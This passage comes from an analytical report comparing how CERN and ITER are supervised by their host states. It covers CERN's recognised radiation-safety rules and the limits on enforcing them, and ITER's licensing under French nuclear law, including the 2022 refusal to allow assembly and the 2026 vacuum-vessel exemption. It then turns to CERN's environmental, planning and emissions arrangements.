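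France and Switzerland take CERN's radioactive waste through the disposal routes set out in their own legislation. CERN writes a study proposing a route for each type of waste, and all three parties must approve the choice. In the study, CERN must divide the waste fairly between the two countries, taking into account its quantity, toxicity and radioactivity, and should aim for the routes that make the most technical and economic sense.

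Roughly, national law applies directly when radioactive material enters the site, leaves it for good or travels on a public road, while CERN's recognised rules apply on site. This division is sensible because waste repositories and motorways have many other users, which makes it hard to apply special rules for CERN there.

### Estimating the dose to people outside the fence

One of the methods that CERN had to submit for approval estimates how much stray radiation reaches the public. ASN referred it to IRSN in September 2022, and IRSN gave its opinion in March 2024.

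For a new facility, CERN uses a Monte Carlo simulation to predict where radiation outside the facility will be highest. The simulation randomly samples the paths of many particles through the equipment and shielding. After start-up, CERN compares the prediction with readings from its monitoring stations, about forty of which measured stray radiation in 2022. If CERN later changes the beam slightly, it scales the earlier result by the number of particles instead of running a new simulation.

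To estimate the yearly dose from the site as a whole, CERN subtracts natural background radiation from its station readings and adds the effect of releases into air and water. It makes separate estimates for adults, ten-year-olds and one-year-olds in nearly eighty groups of people who live, work or spend time nearby. CERN assumes that people are always present and that buildings give them no protection.

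The stations stand just inside the fence, closer to the accelerators than the neighbours are. If the reading at a station corresponds to less than 10 microsieverts (0.01 millisievert, or mSv) a year, CERN assigns that dose to the nearest group, which should overestimate the group's actual dose. (The sievert is a unit that measures the health effect of radiation.) If the reading is higher, CERN uses a simulation to correct for distance. IRSN considered this method acceptable and prudent.

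IRSN found the method satisfactory overall, but it wanted CERN to include nearby residents who may regularly walk or run along its boundary, including stretches far from any house where the radiation could be stronger. The extra dose they receive is probably small. An hour's run every day would add 0.01 mSv a year only if stray radiation on the path were strong enough to give someone standing there permanently 0.24 mSv a year. But IRSN was right to ask, because an estimate based on homes and workplaces cannot rule out a stronger spot elsewhere.

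This review shows that the authorities' experts examine CERN's calculations closely, but also that the procedure is mild, since IRSN wrote only that CERN "should" adopt the extra scenario. The timing is a little puzzling because CERN dates the host states' endorsement of its public dose models to April 2023, eleven months before IRSN gave this opinion. The endorsement may have concerned other parts of the method, such as the releases into air and water that IRSN had reviewed in 2021, or the authorities may have approved the method before IRSN had finished reviewing it.

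### Visits, reported events and doses

The authorities plan their visits together each year and propose dates and topics, which CERN must agree to at a tripartite meeting. They can bring their own experts. After each visit they send CERN a letter with any observations and requests, which CERN must answer. The agreement allows extra visits "if circumstances so dictate" (CERN's English draft), but it does not give inspectors a right to arrive unannounced, and CERN's premises remain inviolable.

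France and Switzerland made two joint visits to CERN in 2024. ASN reported that one dealt with protecting workers from radiation and the other with periodic inspections and tests. Two more visits in 2025 covered the systems that control access to areas with a radiation risk, and emergency management, including an exercise. The authorities judged CERN's practices satisfactory in both years. They had also joined an emergency exercise in 2014, in which CERN simulated a fire and explosion involving a radioactive target, according to CERN's *Visite CDSE-LAB* (2024).

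Two visits a year is not many for a site with several accelerators, but the authorities also review documents, have placed monitoring devices on CERN's site, and measure radiation in the surrounding area every year. Their measurements matter because most other figures on CERN's radiation come from CERN itself.

Article 9 requires CERN to report any significant event without delay, using the International Nuclear Event Scale, which regulators worldwide use to rate how serious nuclear incidents are. The French regulator's summaries for 2024 and 2025 mention no such event at CERN, but each is only a paragraph long, so the omission is weak evidence that none occurred.

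The evidence on doses is better. CERN estimates that nobody living nearby received as much as 0.01 mSv from its activities in 2024. The European limit for the public is 1 mSv a year from all regulated artificial sources combined, and people receive about 3 mSv a year from natural ones. CERN has committed to staying below 0.3 mSv. It aims to stay below 0.02 mSv up to 2030, which would still allow some increase over 2024 as its research programme expands.

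Workers receive more, but their doses are also well within the limits. The legal maximum is 20 mSv a year for the most exposed category of radiation workers, and CERN aims for no more than 3 mSv. According to figures from Forkel-Wirth and colleagues, nobody reached 5 mSv in any year from 2006 to 2015. Exposure tends to rise when the machines stop, because technicians then work close to radioactive equipment. In 2014, during a long shutdown, one person out of 9,580 exceeded 3 mSv. In 2015, about 89 per cent of the people monitored recorded no dose.

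The 2010 agreement may not have caused these good results, because doses were already low under the earlier agreements. In 2009, the last full year before the signing, no one at CERN reached 4 mSv. But the figures show no obvious decline in safety after CERN moved from French nuclear installation rules to recognised internal rules.

### If CERN refuses a request

The agreement's main weakness is that the authorities have few formal powers when CERN disagrees with them. They can refuse to recognise a rule, make observations and make requests, but the agreement does not let them fine CERN or order an accelerator to stop. ASNR has stronger powers under ordinary French law, and in 2025 it made the continued operation of Cabri, a French research reactor, conditional on its operator supplying further studies of fire, earthquakes and the spread of radioactive material. The authorities could ask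 CERN for the same studies, and CERN would have to answer, but the agreement does not expressly oblige it to supply them.

Article 4 of the treaty still requires CERN to keep the effects of radiation on workers, the public and the environment as low as reasonably achievable. If inspectors found a gap in the shielding that CERN could easily close, leaving it open could breach the treaty even if the inspectors could not order the repair.

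In a serious case, the Swiss Federal Council and the French government could intervene. Article 10 preserves their right under CERN's older agreements with each host state to take appropriate measures for their own security. These may include asking CERN to suspend operations, though that would still be a request. The wording allows other measures but does not list them. An inspector who found a fault could not invoke this right alone, because it belongs to the two governments.

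Disputes follow a slower route under Article 12. The parties first try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, the dispute goes to the president of the CERN Council, who can attempt a settlement or put the question to the Council. France and Switzerland each had one of the Council's twenty-four votes at the end of 2024. If that also fails, a single arbitrator decides under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. This process could resolve a disagreement about whether a rule is equivalent to national law, but it would be far too slow to deal with an ongoing radiation leak.

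Any party can also leave the agreement on three years' notice. Leaving would not automatically revive the earlier conventions, so a host state that left without negotiating a replacement could end up with less supervision than before. The notice period gives the parties time to negotiate one, but it makes withdrawal a weak threat in a dispute over a single machine.

In practice, the host states' strongest leverage may come from the areas where national law applies directly. CERN needs permits to import and export radioactive material, somewhere to send its waste, and accreditation for its dosimetry service. A state could put pressure on CERN by refusing any of these, but no refusal would stop a beam immediately, and the state would have to justify each one under the relevant law and respect its duty of good faith.

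CERN and the regulators both defend the arrangement on practical grounds. Angela Goehring-Crinon, CERN's legal adviser on radiation safety, says that it keeps CERN in line with good practice in Europe while allowing for its unusual technology. One result is a simplified method, developed by CERN and approved by the host states, for checking components that have probably not become radioactive. Technicians can use it to clear such parts quickly during a shutdown. The arrangement also gave the regulators a wider role. According to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), the two states now had a common legal basis for supervising the whole CERN site, including any future facilities.

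That case is persuasive for an organization that wants to cooperate. CERN depends on its hosts for land, electricity and political support, and it would need all three for the larger collider it hopes to build. The method also suits radiation safety because the authorities can compare CERN's rules with existing, detailed national laws and international standards. But the visits and dose figures come from years in which the parties appear to have largely agreed, so they offer little evidence of how well the system would work if CERN decided a safety request was too expensive.

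Outsiders also have trouble judging how demanding the authorities are. In 2010 CERN promised the authorities full documentation of its safety arrangements, but the agreement does not require anyone to publish the recognised rules, the minutes of the meetings or the letters that follow visits. Anyone can read ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 26 mai 2025* (2025), which the regulator sent to the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray laboratory in Grenoble, after inspecting it under French law. For CERN, ASNR gives only the verdict "satisfactory" in its annual report and does not list the requests it made. Public meetings help a little. CPDP's *Les grands collisionneurs du CERN* (2026) lists an ASNR official, CERN's head of safety and a member of a local residents' collective among the speakers at a July 2026 webinar on lessons for the planned collider. Publishing the visit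 letters and CERN's replies would help more, without requiring CERN to give up any of its immunity.

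## Nuclear safety at ITER: submission to the French regulator

The French nuclear regulator can refuse ITER permission to build, whereas it can only ask CERN to make changes. ITER's machine is a tokamak, in which magnetic fields hold a very hot gas, or plasma, inside a ring-shaped steel vessel so that hydrogen nuclei fuse. Part of the fuel will be tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the neutrons from fusion will make the vessel radioactive too. ITER's members dealt with these hazards by promising that the organization would obey French safety law.

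### How ITER became a French nuclear operator

Article 14 of ITER's founding treaty requires the organization to observe French laws and regulations in seven fields: nuclear safety, radiation protection, nuclear substances, licensing, the environment, the health and safety of workers and the public, and security against malicious acts such as sabotage. The Director-General is responsible for safety and for obtaining the necessary permits. The treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, as such treaties usually do, but this rule is "without prejudice to Article 14", so staff can follow a French safety order without compromising their independence. Council decisions on Article 14 matters also need Euratom's agreement, so the other six members cannot outvote it to loosen compliance.

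Outside the listed fields, French law generally applies to ITER only if ITER has accepted it in a contract, according to Grammatico-Vidal's *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*. On this reading, French data protection law would not apply to ITER, although the treaty leaves the point open. Grammatico-Vidal was the head legal adviser of the French agency that supports ITER, so the reading does not come from someone with an interest in keeping French law out.

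ITER counts as a major nuclear facility because of its tritium. French law sets the threshold at about 27 grams, and ITER may hold up to 4 kilograms. Two earlier fusion machines, JET in England and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law instead. ITER became a nuclear operator on 31 January 2008, the day it applied for a licence. No international organization had operated such a facility in France before.

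### From the safety file to the creation decree

An operator first sets out its main safety choices and then applies for a creation decree, which authorises it to build. ITER's application consisted of fourteen files, including a preliminary safety report and an environmental impact study, according to *Regulatory framework for ITER* (Elbez-Uzan, 2020), a presentation by the head of ITER's licensing division. ASN, the regulator at the time, rejected the first version and asked for improvements. ITER filed a new version in March 2010 and updated it five times over the next thirteen months. It ran to 6,000 pages, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

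The public inquiry lasted from 15 June to 4 August 2011, and the inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion that September. An environmental authority, the local information committee, the regional prefect and the European Commission also gave opinions. ASN gave its opinion three days before the government issued the decree, published in the Journal officiel de la République française as *Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* (2012). The process took four years and nine months, and nearly half of that time passed before ITER filed its second version.

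The decree limits the machine's fusion power to 700 megawatts and lists accidents that ITER must prevent or contain, such as an explosion of dust or hydrogen inside the vessel. A year later, ASN's *Décision no 2013-DC-0379* (2013) added 70 requirements specific to ITER. ITER commented on the draft, but no member of the public did in the three weeks allowed.

ITER will need further approvals before it can operate with radioactive materials, and to get them it must submit a full safety report and operating rules. After that, it must reassess the facility's safety every ten years, and dismantling will require another decree.

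### Inspections and hold points

French inspectors visit ITER under the headquarters agreement, which the Journal officiel de la République française published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008). The Director-General and the French authorities agree on a programme that sets a minimum and maximum number of inspections, including unannounced ones. The agreement initially set a range of five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year. By 2020 the range was three to fifteen, and inspectors also visited manufacturers abroad.

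ITER's premises are inviolable, but the agreement treats the Director-General as having consented in advance to every inspection in the programme. If inspectors find an anomaly, they can keep returning until both sides agree that ITER has fully corrected it. ITER therefore retains formal control over entry but has given up most of its power to exclude safety inspectors.

ITER must stop at certain stages, called hold points, until the regulator, ASN, approves the next step. ASN cleared the first in July 2014, when it let ITER pour the part of the concrete slab that supports the tokamak. It cleared the second in 2016, for a cell housing equipment that heats the plasma. The third covers assembly of the tokamak inside the cryostat, a large container that keeps the magnets cold.

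The first plasma, made with ordinary hydrogen, is subject to a less strict rule than the hold points. ITER may go ahead if ASN has made no observations within a year of receiving the file, whereas work at a hold point stays stopped until ASN acts.

### The refusal to allow assembly in 2022

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked the French regulator, ASN, for permission to begin assembling the tokamak equipment inside the cryostat. ASN had a year to answer and refused on 25 January 2022. Its letter, *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022), gave several reasons, many concerning radiation and weight.

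ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum it had to design the facility for. Its radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time, so they did not show that workers would be adequately protected. The shielding design was also unfinished. The slab has to carry the shielding's weight, but ITER's model of the building did not include the latest weight changes. The model also left out an extreme earthquake and the fact that the slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings, a defect ITER already knew about.

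Separately, the first two of the nine sectors that ITER must weld together to form the vessel arrived with the wrong dimensions. ASN therefore had no assurance that the planned methods of welding and checking the sectors would work.

ASN wanted answers at this stage because of the slab. In 2014 it had let ITER pour the concrete on the understanding that ITER would show, before installing the equipment, that the slab could bear the load. By 2022 the slab was in place, but the design of what would stand on it was still changing. ITER considers welding the first two sectors together irreversible, so this was the last convenient moment to check.

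ITER played down the refusal in public. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, wrote that ASN had asked for "some further clarifications" and that the assembly schedule had not been affected so far. ITER hoped to supply the main answers by mid-year. But ASN had recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside contributors, and wanted a complete new file based on a finalised design.

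That took much longer than a few months. According to ASNR, ASN's successor, ITER had placed three sectors in the tokamak pit by the end of 2025 but still could not begin assembling the vessel, and it planned to submit a new application in 2026. The sectors' presence in the pit is a little puzzling, because under the requirement as amended in 2017, assembly begins when ITER installs the first tokamak component. ITER interpreted the hold point as forbidding welding, and ASNR's account suggests that the regulator accepted this interpretation.

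It is hard to say how much the refusal delayed ITER or raised its costs. ASN's letter and Perrier's article give no figures for either. The four years before the planned new application are a poor measure of the delay, because ITER would have had to deal with the badly fitting sectors anyway and the pandemic had already disrupted the schedule. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a new project plan in June 2024 put the first deuterium-deuterium fusion, which uses a heavier form of hydrogen, in 2035, but this date reflects problems across the whole project.

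ASN required ITER to finish the shielding, recalculate the loads and, if worker protection conflicted with the strength of the building, explain how the conflict would restrict future operation. It did not order any particular design change. ITER needed to do much of this work at some point anyway. If it had welded the vessel first and then found that the slab was overloaded, the repair would have been far harder, so the refusal may have saved time overall.

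### The vacuum vessel decision of April 2026

French law has special rules for nuclear pressure equipment, a category developed with conventional fission reactors in mind. The main danger to a vessel in those reactors is that the pressure of the water inside will burst it. ITER's vessel holds a near-vacuum, but cooling water under pressure flows between its two steel walls. In 2009 the authorities classified the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, as ITER had proposed.

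ITER asked to undo this in March 2025. French law exempts casings and mechanisms, such as engines and pumps, for which pressure is not a significant design factor. In *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER*, Martinez (2025) argued on ITER's behalf that the vessel mainly has to withstand electromagnetic forces. If the plasma drifts up or down out of control, it drives electric currents through the vessel's walls, and the magnetic field pushes on those currents. Martinez calculated that the worst such event would deform the vessel 4.43 times as much as the highest water pressure, after adjusting for the different safety limits in the two cases.

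In ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025), the regulator's experts objected that ITER had compared the water pressure with a very rare event, although ITER's own guide called for a comparison under normal operating conditions. With a more common plasma event, the ratio fell to 2.7. The experts also asked for the stresses in the steel. In the ordinary parts of the vessel, the plasma event produced up to 50 megapascals and the water pressure about 20, a ratio of 2.5. Around openings and other irregular places, the figures were 100 and 50, a ratio of only 2.

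ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) granted the exemption on 14 April 2026, on the ground that the forces from water pressure were small compared with the electromagnetic ones. That is a generous description of a ratio of 2 to 2.5. The experts had also noted that the pressure rules could apply to the vessel if the aim was to prevent it from bursting under any imposed load. The decision is still defensible, because electromagnetic forces do dominate and the vessel remained under nuclear regulation, but it involved judgement.

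The conditions still subject ITER to considerable supervision. Within twelve months ITER must list the safety requirements for the vessel, based on recognised codes or standards. An approved outside body must check manufacture and installation, and ITER must define which weld defects are acceptable. ITER must also submit a monitoring programme at least a year before the first experiments.

No official figure exists for the time or money saved. In ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026), Director-General Pietro Barabaschi called the change "very important for the timely progress of the ITER project" and mentioned guidelines on the maximum size of weld defects. The main saving probably comes from those guidelines, since ITER could avoid some repairs if the criteria suit the vessel. The exemption did not make the vessel lighter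 or simpler. Martinez argued that the walls would need the same thickness even without water.

ITER must also replace the old rules with its own requirements and manage the change partway through manufacture. Before applying, it had lowered the water pressure and temperature for baking, which heats the vessel to drive out impurities. This helped its case that pressure was a minor load. ASNR wants to know how the change will affect safety and the machine's performance against its safety objectives.

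### What France could do if ITER disobeyed

Suppose ITER welded two sectors together without permission. Under Article 12 of the annex to the headquarters agreement, the French authorities would first notify ITER of the corrective measures they considered necessary and set a deadline. If the two sides found no solution in time, the authorities could take or impose any interim measure, including, in an emergency, ordering ITER to suspend operation. If the risk were serious and imminent, they could act at once. For comparison, under a provision quoted in a record of the Assemblée nationale, the minister responsible for nuclear safety may suspend any French nuclear installation that poses grave risks.

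ITER might reply that Article 4 of the same agreement protects it from provisional administrative constraint. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, but the annex is part of the agreement and deals specifically with breaches of Article 14, so the better reading is that a French stop order would be valid and would bind ITER. It is less clear whether officials could carry out the order themselves, for instance by cutting the power. The words "take or impose" suggest that they sometimes could.

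Punishment would be much harder, because a French court could not fine ITER for the unauthorised weld unless the Council waived immunity. The founding treaty requires that decision to be unanimous, so any one of the seven members could block it. The headquarters agreement lifts immunity for traffic offences involving ITER's vehicles, but not for breaches of nuclear safety rules.

ITER has better access to the courts than the regulator does. It had two months to challenge the 2026 decision in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. If negotiations fail, either party to the headquarters agreement can take a dispute over it to arbitration.

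People harmed by an accident would have difficulty getting compensation. Grammatico-Vidal explains that the Paris Convention, which makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, does not cover fusion. Under the founding treaty, ITER must compensate for damage for which it is legally liable, but this obligation does not waive its immunity. If the cost exceeded the budget and insurance, the members could pay more only by unanimous agreement.

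In practice, France's best protection is that ITER will keep needing ASNR's permission. ITER would gain little by welding the vessel in defiance of ASNR if ASNR then refused to let it receive tritium. This pressure should work well because ITER wants to run its machine, but it would weaken once ITER had all its approvals.

### Submission compared with recognition of equivalence

| | Submission at ITER | Recognition at CERN |
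|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | French lawmakers and the regulator | CERN, with French and Swiss recognition |
| Who can stop work | The regulator at hold points, and the French authorities by interim order | Mainly CERN, though the host governments can ask it to suspend operations and take security measures |
| Fit with a novel machine | General nuclear law, adjusted by special requirements and exemptions | Rules that CERN writes for its own machines |
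| What the public can see | Decisions, some expert opinions and inspection letters | A brief verdict in the regulator's annual report |

CERN's model makes it easier to fit rules to unusual machines. ITER spent seventeen years in a category that its own engineers came to regard as wrong. However, ITER had proposed that category itself, and French law gave it considerable freedom in other respects. Elbez-Uzan describes the system as a limited set of fixed requirements that leaves operators a lot of freedom to choose how they demonstrate safety. The 70 requirements of 2013 were also written specifically for ITER, so submission did not simply mean applying power-station rules to a tokamak.

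An organization that submits to host-state law also takes on the gaps in that law. France had no separate category for fusion machines when ITER applied. Britain now regulates fusion like other non-nuclear uses of radioactive material, and the United States was consulting on its own fusion rules in spring 2026, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026).

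Submission is clearly better for outsiders who want to judge the regulator. Anyone can compare ITER's figure of 4.43 with the experts' figure of 2 and decide whether ASNR was too lenient. The regulator also publishes letters about individual inspections, such as ASN's *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2022), which followed a visit to check how ITER supervised its contractors, and ITER issues public reports on nuclear safety. The documents in ITER's archives are inviolable, but this has not kept the main disagreements secret.

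The strongest argument for submission is that someone outside the project can stop it before an irreversible mistake. ITER's managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule, and in 2022 they wanted to proceed with an unfinished design. France also has good reason to insist on its own standards, because it will take over the radioactive site and dismantle it when the experiments end.

The main argument against submission is that it gives one country's authorities power over a project that seven members pay for. UN lawyers raised this worry about host states' courts in 1980, and it applies equally to a regulator that can delay assembly for years. ITER's members accepted the risk in advance and limited it in places. For example, if France changes its law on dismantling or radioactive waste, it must pay any resulting increase in the dismantling fund, unless the change follows new international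 standards. This gives France less reason to tighten those rules at the other members' expense.

Recognition suits an organization like CERN, which has two host states and long experience with its own technology. It avoids two conflicting sets of national rules and lets the people who understand the machines write the detailed rules. But it depends on the organization's willingness to accept unwelcome requests. Experience at ITER suggests that managers under time pressure may treat their project's design problems as less urgent than a regulator would.

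The argument for submission is therefore the stronger one when work is dangerous and hard to undo. Its most valuable feature is the hold point, which can work even if the host state does not write all the rules. CERN and its host states, for example, could add hold points to their agreement while CERN continues to write its own safety code.

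## Environmental and planning rules at CERN

CERN's radiation agreement with France and Switzerland does not cover noise from its transformers, water it drains into nearby streams or greenhouse gases that leak from its detectors. For these, CERN writes its own rules or follows a host state's, and discusses the results with local officials, who have no powers comparable to the hold points at ITER. Planning control is stricter, because CERN applies for building permission much as other developers do.

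### The 2007 memorandum and its committee

In 2007 CERN signed a memorandum of cooperation with the environmental authorities of the Canton of Geneva and of Gex and Nantua, two neighbouring French sub-prefectures (local offices of the French state). The memorandum set up a tripartite committee for the environment, which holds two plenary meetings a year and regular technical meetings, according to CERN's *A strategy for the environment*. The committee deals only with non-radiological matters. CERN describes it as a place to coordinate and does not mention any procedure for it to approve CERN's rules, whereas the French and Swiss authorities do approve CERN's rules on radiation.

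CERN bases its environmental rules on those of its host states. Where it has no rule of its own, it adopts "the most relevant regulation of the two Host States", according to the same page. CERN's latest environment report says instead that national law applies according to territory. Under the older wording, CERN could decide that the Swiss storage rule was more relevant to a solvent store on the French side of the site, whereas under the newer wording the French rule applies automatically.

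The newer wording is clearer and leaves CERN less discretion. But in both versions CERN is describing its own practice, and a host state that wanted to hold CERN to a particular rule would have a stronger case if it could cite a treaty. Switzerland could cite CERN's duty to cooperate over police regulations, but it would have to argue that the environmental rule counts as a police regulation.

The arrangement has worked fairly well for noise. In a 2019 policy agreed with the host-state authorities, CERN promised to keep noise at its perimeter no more than 3 decibels above the levels it measured there in 2018, when all the accelerators were running. CERN measures noise at 70 places every year, by day and by night, and presents the results to the committee. In 2023 and 2024 it found excessive noise in three places and received four complaints. Electrical equipment caused three of the complaints,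 which CERN dealt with by putting up concrete radiation-shielding blocks. The fourth concerned cooling equipment, which CERN was considering replacing during the next long shutdown.

CERN monitors its waste water against its own criteria, which it says comply with host-state regulations, and sends the results to the authorities every quarter. Some of the streams that receive this water are small and sensitive, and CERN aims to cut the zinc it releases into one of them, the Nant d'Avril, by 90 per cent by 2030. CERN also keeps an electronic register of chemicals, which had more than 3,000 validated entries at the end of 2024. Users had recently checked only about 1,400 of them, so the register may not always show what is in a given building.

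Contractors on the site must dispose of their waste under the host state's rules and report it to CERN. The authorities can act against these firms directly. CERN admits that its data on this waste are incomplete.

CERN reports that it incurred no fine or other sanction in 2023 or 2024, although drilling work caused a significant leak in its water network. The lack of sanctions is weak evidence of good performance, because CERN's immunity would make it hard for an authority to fine it.

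### The transformer station at Cessy

In 2022 CERN wanted to build a transformer station at Cessy, in France, where the collider's CMS detector stands. The station would take electricity from an underground line and reduce its voltage from 66 to 18 kilovolts. It would cover 525 square metres, with a small building and a 651-square-metre filter to smooth the supply.

French law requires a case-by-case examination of certain types of project to decide whether the developer must carry out a full environmental assessment. The list includes new transformer stations of 63 kilovolts or more, so CERN's station was just large enough to qualify. CERN completed its application on 9 May 2022. The prefect of the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, who represents the French state there, was responsible for the decision, and an official in the regional environment directorate signed it on the prefect's behalf.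 The regional health agency and the local planning directorate also submitted contributions.

DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes' *Décision de l’Autorité chargée de l’examen au cas par cas* (2022), issued on 1 June, exempted CERN from carrying out an environmental assessment. The site lay outside any protected natural area and any protection zone for drinking water, and the nearest homes were more than 300 metres away. The prefect relied on information CERN had supplied. CERN still had to follow other regulations and obtain any other permits the project needed, and would have to apply again if it changed the project in a way that could significantly harm the environment.

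The decision treats CERN as an ordinary applicant. It cites the French environmental code and the EU directive on environmental assessment, and does not mention CERN's immunity or its agreement with France. The prefect evidently regarded the procedure as applicable, and CERN followed it, although CERN's application does not by itself prove that French law bound it.

If the prefect had demanded an assessment, CERN could have asked for a review and then gone to the administrative court in Lyon. A neighbour who objected to the exemption could have challenged it only as part of a case against the decision authorising the project. Because the defendant would normally be the French authority that gave permission, CERN's immunity should not have stopped the court from hearing the case, which makes planning law unusually useful to outsiders.

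Planning control over CERN works mainly because CERN asks for permission before it builds. If it had started digging without permission, its inviolability and immunity would have made enforcement harder. CERN has good reason to ask because it will need French permission again for later projects.

### Switzerland's new planning procedure

On the Swiss side, CERN has needed a building permit from the Canton of Geneva for all its construction. The most complex planning procedures take about eight years, according to the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Message concernant la modification de la loi fédérale sur l’encouragement* (2024), in which the Swiss government proposed a reform. The Confederation has granted CERN building rights over 71 hectares in the canton, but CERN cannot currently build on 60 of them, mostly because they are farmland or forest.

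On 27 September 2024, the Swiss parliament adopted a law that moves decisions on CERN's most important projects from the canton of Geneva to the federal government. Geneva had asked for the change. A project qualifies if it extends CERN's built area or has strategic importance, as the cavern for the ATLAS detector did. Geneva keeps control of renovations and most other work on land that CERN has already built up.

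Projects of this kind used to need three cantonal steps: a master plan, a land-use plan and a building permit. The new law replaces these with two federal steps. A sectoral plan first sets out where CERN may build projects with major effects on land and the environment, and the federal authority then approves the detailed plans for each project. That approval includes every permit required by federal law, and CERN needs no cantonal permit. The federal authority must still take cantonal law into account, unless that law would disproportionately hamper the project.

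CERN remains subject to environmental law under the reform. It must submit an environmental impact report for projects with the largest effects. Smaller projects need a shorter statement that identifies the areas affected and confirms that the project complies with the law. Under the ordinary procedure, the public can inspect the documents and object for 30 days. After that, opponents can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Federal Supreme Court.

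The courts may review only whether an approval is lawful, not whether it is wise. The Swiss Federal Council justified this limit by citing CERN's special status under its 1955 headquarters agreement. That status therefore affects the review of a government decision even though nobody is suing CERN. The law also allows the compulsory purchase of land for CERN's projects, at CERN's expense, if negotiations with the owners fail.

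The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SEFRI) both prepares the sectoral plan and approves the projects, which may be a weakness. Its main job is to promote research, so it may be inclined to favour a laboratory that the government is eager to support. When environmental groups asked for stronger provisions during the consultation, the government replied that existing environmental laws would continue to apply. That is a fair answer about the content of the rules, but it does not address who applies them.

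The Swiss government consulted Geneva, its communes and the public on the draft sectoral plan in 2025 (Feuille fédérale, *Plan sectoriel pour les constructions et installations du CERN (PS CERN)*, 2025). SEFRI expected the law, the detailed ordinance and the plan to take effect together during 2026. Until they do, Geneva's procedures continue to apply.

A new organization in Geneva could not count on the same treatment, because the government limited the law to CERN and said it should not become a precedent for other intergovernmental organizations in Switzerland.

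### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would be the world's largest particle collider and would lie under both France and Switzerland. It would succeed the LHC, which CERN expects to exhaust its potential for discoveries between about 2040 and 2045. In October 2025, two members of the French parliament, one from each house, called for a thorough public debate on the collider's local and environmental effects (Voynet and Loisier, 2025, *Le projet de « futur collisionneur circulaire » (FCC) du CERN*).

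Under French law, the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP) handles such debates. CERN asked for the commission's advice well before it had to. According to CNDP (2025), a first advisory mission reported in February 2025, and CERN then asked for a second while it prepared its formal referral. CERN made the referral jointly with RTE, which runs the French electricity transmission grid and would have to connect the collider. According to CNDP's *Futur collisionneur circulaire et son raccordement électrique en Haute-Savoie*, the commission decided on a full public debate because of the project's effects on the area, the economy and the environment.

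The French debate ran from 2 June to 1 October 2026 and a separate Swiss consultation from 18 May to 2 October, according to CERN's *The public consultation process for the Future Circular Collider (FCC) project begins*. Independent guarantors oversaw the Swiss consultation. The French debate went beyond the details of the design, and a June webinar addressed whether CERN should build the collider, drop it or do something else (Chevallier, Morel and Simon, 2026, *Le projet du CERN*, webinar slides).

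Neither process could give CERN permission to build. The French commission's debates are meant to record the full range of opinions and are not referendums. CERN's member states must first decide whether they want the collider. If they do, Swiss approval would go through the new federal procedure. In France, a project of this size would almost certainly need the environmental assessment that the prefect did not require at Cessy.

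The collider would therefore need separate planning decisions in each country. CERN and its host states solved a similar problem for radiation by adopting one set of rules for the whole site, but the Swiss sectoral plan applies only in Switzerland. If either country refused to approve its part of the tunnel, CERN could not build the ring as designed, so each host state would in effect have a veto it could use without challenging CERN's immunity.

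France can also exercise control through RTE. In CERN and RTE's *Projet du Futur Collisionneur Circulaire* (2026), the file for the two consultations, RTE is responsible for the part on connecting CERN's French sites to the grid. RTE is a French company, so the French authorities can regulate the connection in the usual way.

### Targets for emissions and water

CERN also sets its own numerical environmental targets. Its directors and department heads approve them, so they are management goals rather than legal limits. The first set runs to the end of Run 3, the accelerators' latest operating period, which began in 2022 and was due to end in mid-2026.

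| | 2018 | 2024 | Ceiling for the end of Run 3 | Ceiling for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | 192,100 | 170,024 | 138,300 | about 96,000 |
| Water (megalitres) | 3,477 | 2,895 | 3,651 | 3,600 |
| Electricity (gigawatt-hours) | about 1,250 | 1,290 | 1,317 | 1,500 |

CERN promised to cut its direct emissions by 28 per cent from their 2018 level. By 2024 it had cut them by about 11 per cent, which left them 23 per cent above the promised level. Emissions fell from 184,173 tonnes in 2022 to 170,482 in 2023 but hardly changed in 2024. In August 2026 CERN's website still gave the 2024 figure, and CERN's next report will cover 2025 and 2026.

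Cook (2025), in *Zooming in on the CERN Environment report*, told colleagues in May 2025 that there was "no showstopper" to meeting the target by the first year of the long shutdown after Run 3. That is an easier test than the original one, because the baseline year, 2018, was a year of operation and emissions probably drop when the experiments stop. If CERN gets below 138,300 tonnes in a year when its machines ran for only six months, that will be weak evidence that it has fixed the problem.

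CERN plans to update the factors it uses to convert other gases into CO2 equivalent, and it will recalculate its past emissions and targets to match. The next figures will therefore be comparable with the recalculated ceiling, not with 138,300.

Most of the emissions come from the detectors. Guida (2024), in *CERN and the Environment Town Hall meeting*, attributed about 90 per cent of direct emissions to the experiments. Many detectors use fluorinated gases, some of which warm the climate far more than the same weight of CO2. The gases help to detect particles and cool sensitive equipment, but they leak from the pipework. The leaks are hard to find because the detectors are packed into tight spaces.

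CERN has made some progress. At ATLAS, it replaced 30 per cent of one such gas with CO2 in one type of detector. At CMS, a plant that began full operation in 2024 recovers about 80 per cent of the same gas from the mixture it treats. CERN is also switching detector cooling to CO2, but much of that work and the main campaign of leak repairs have to wait for the long shutdown.

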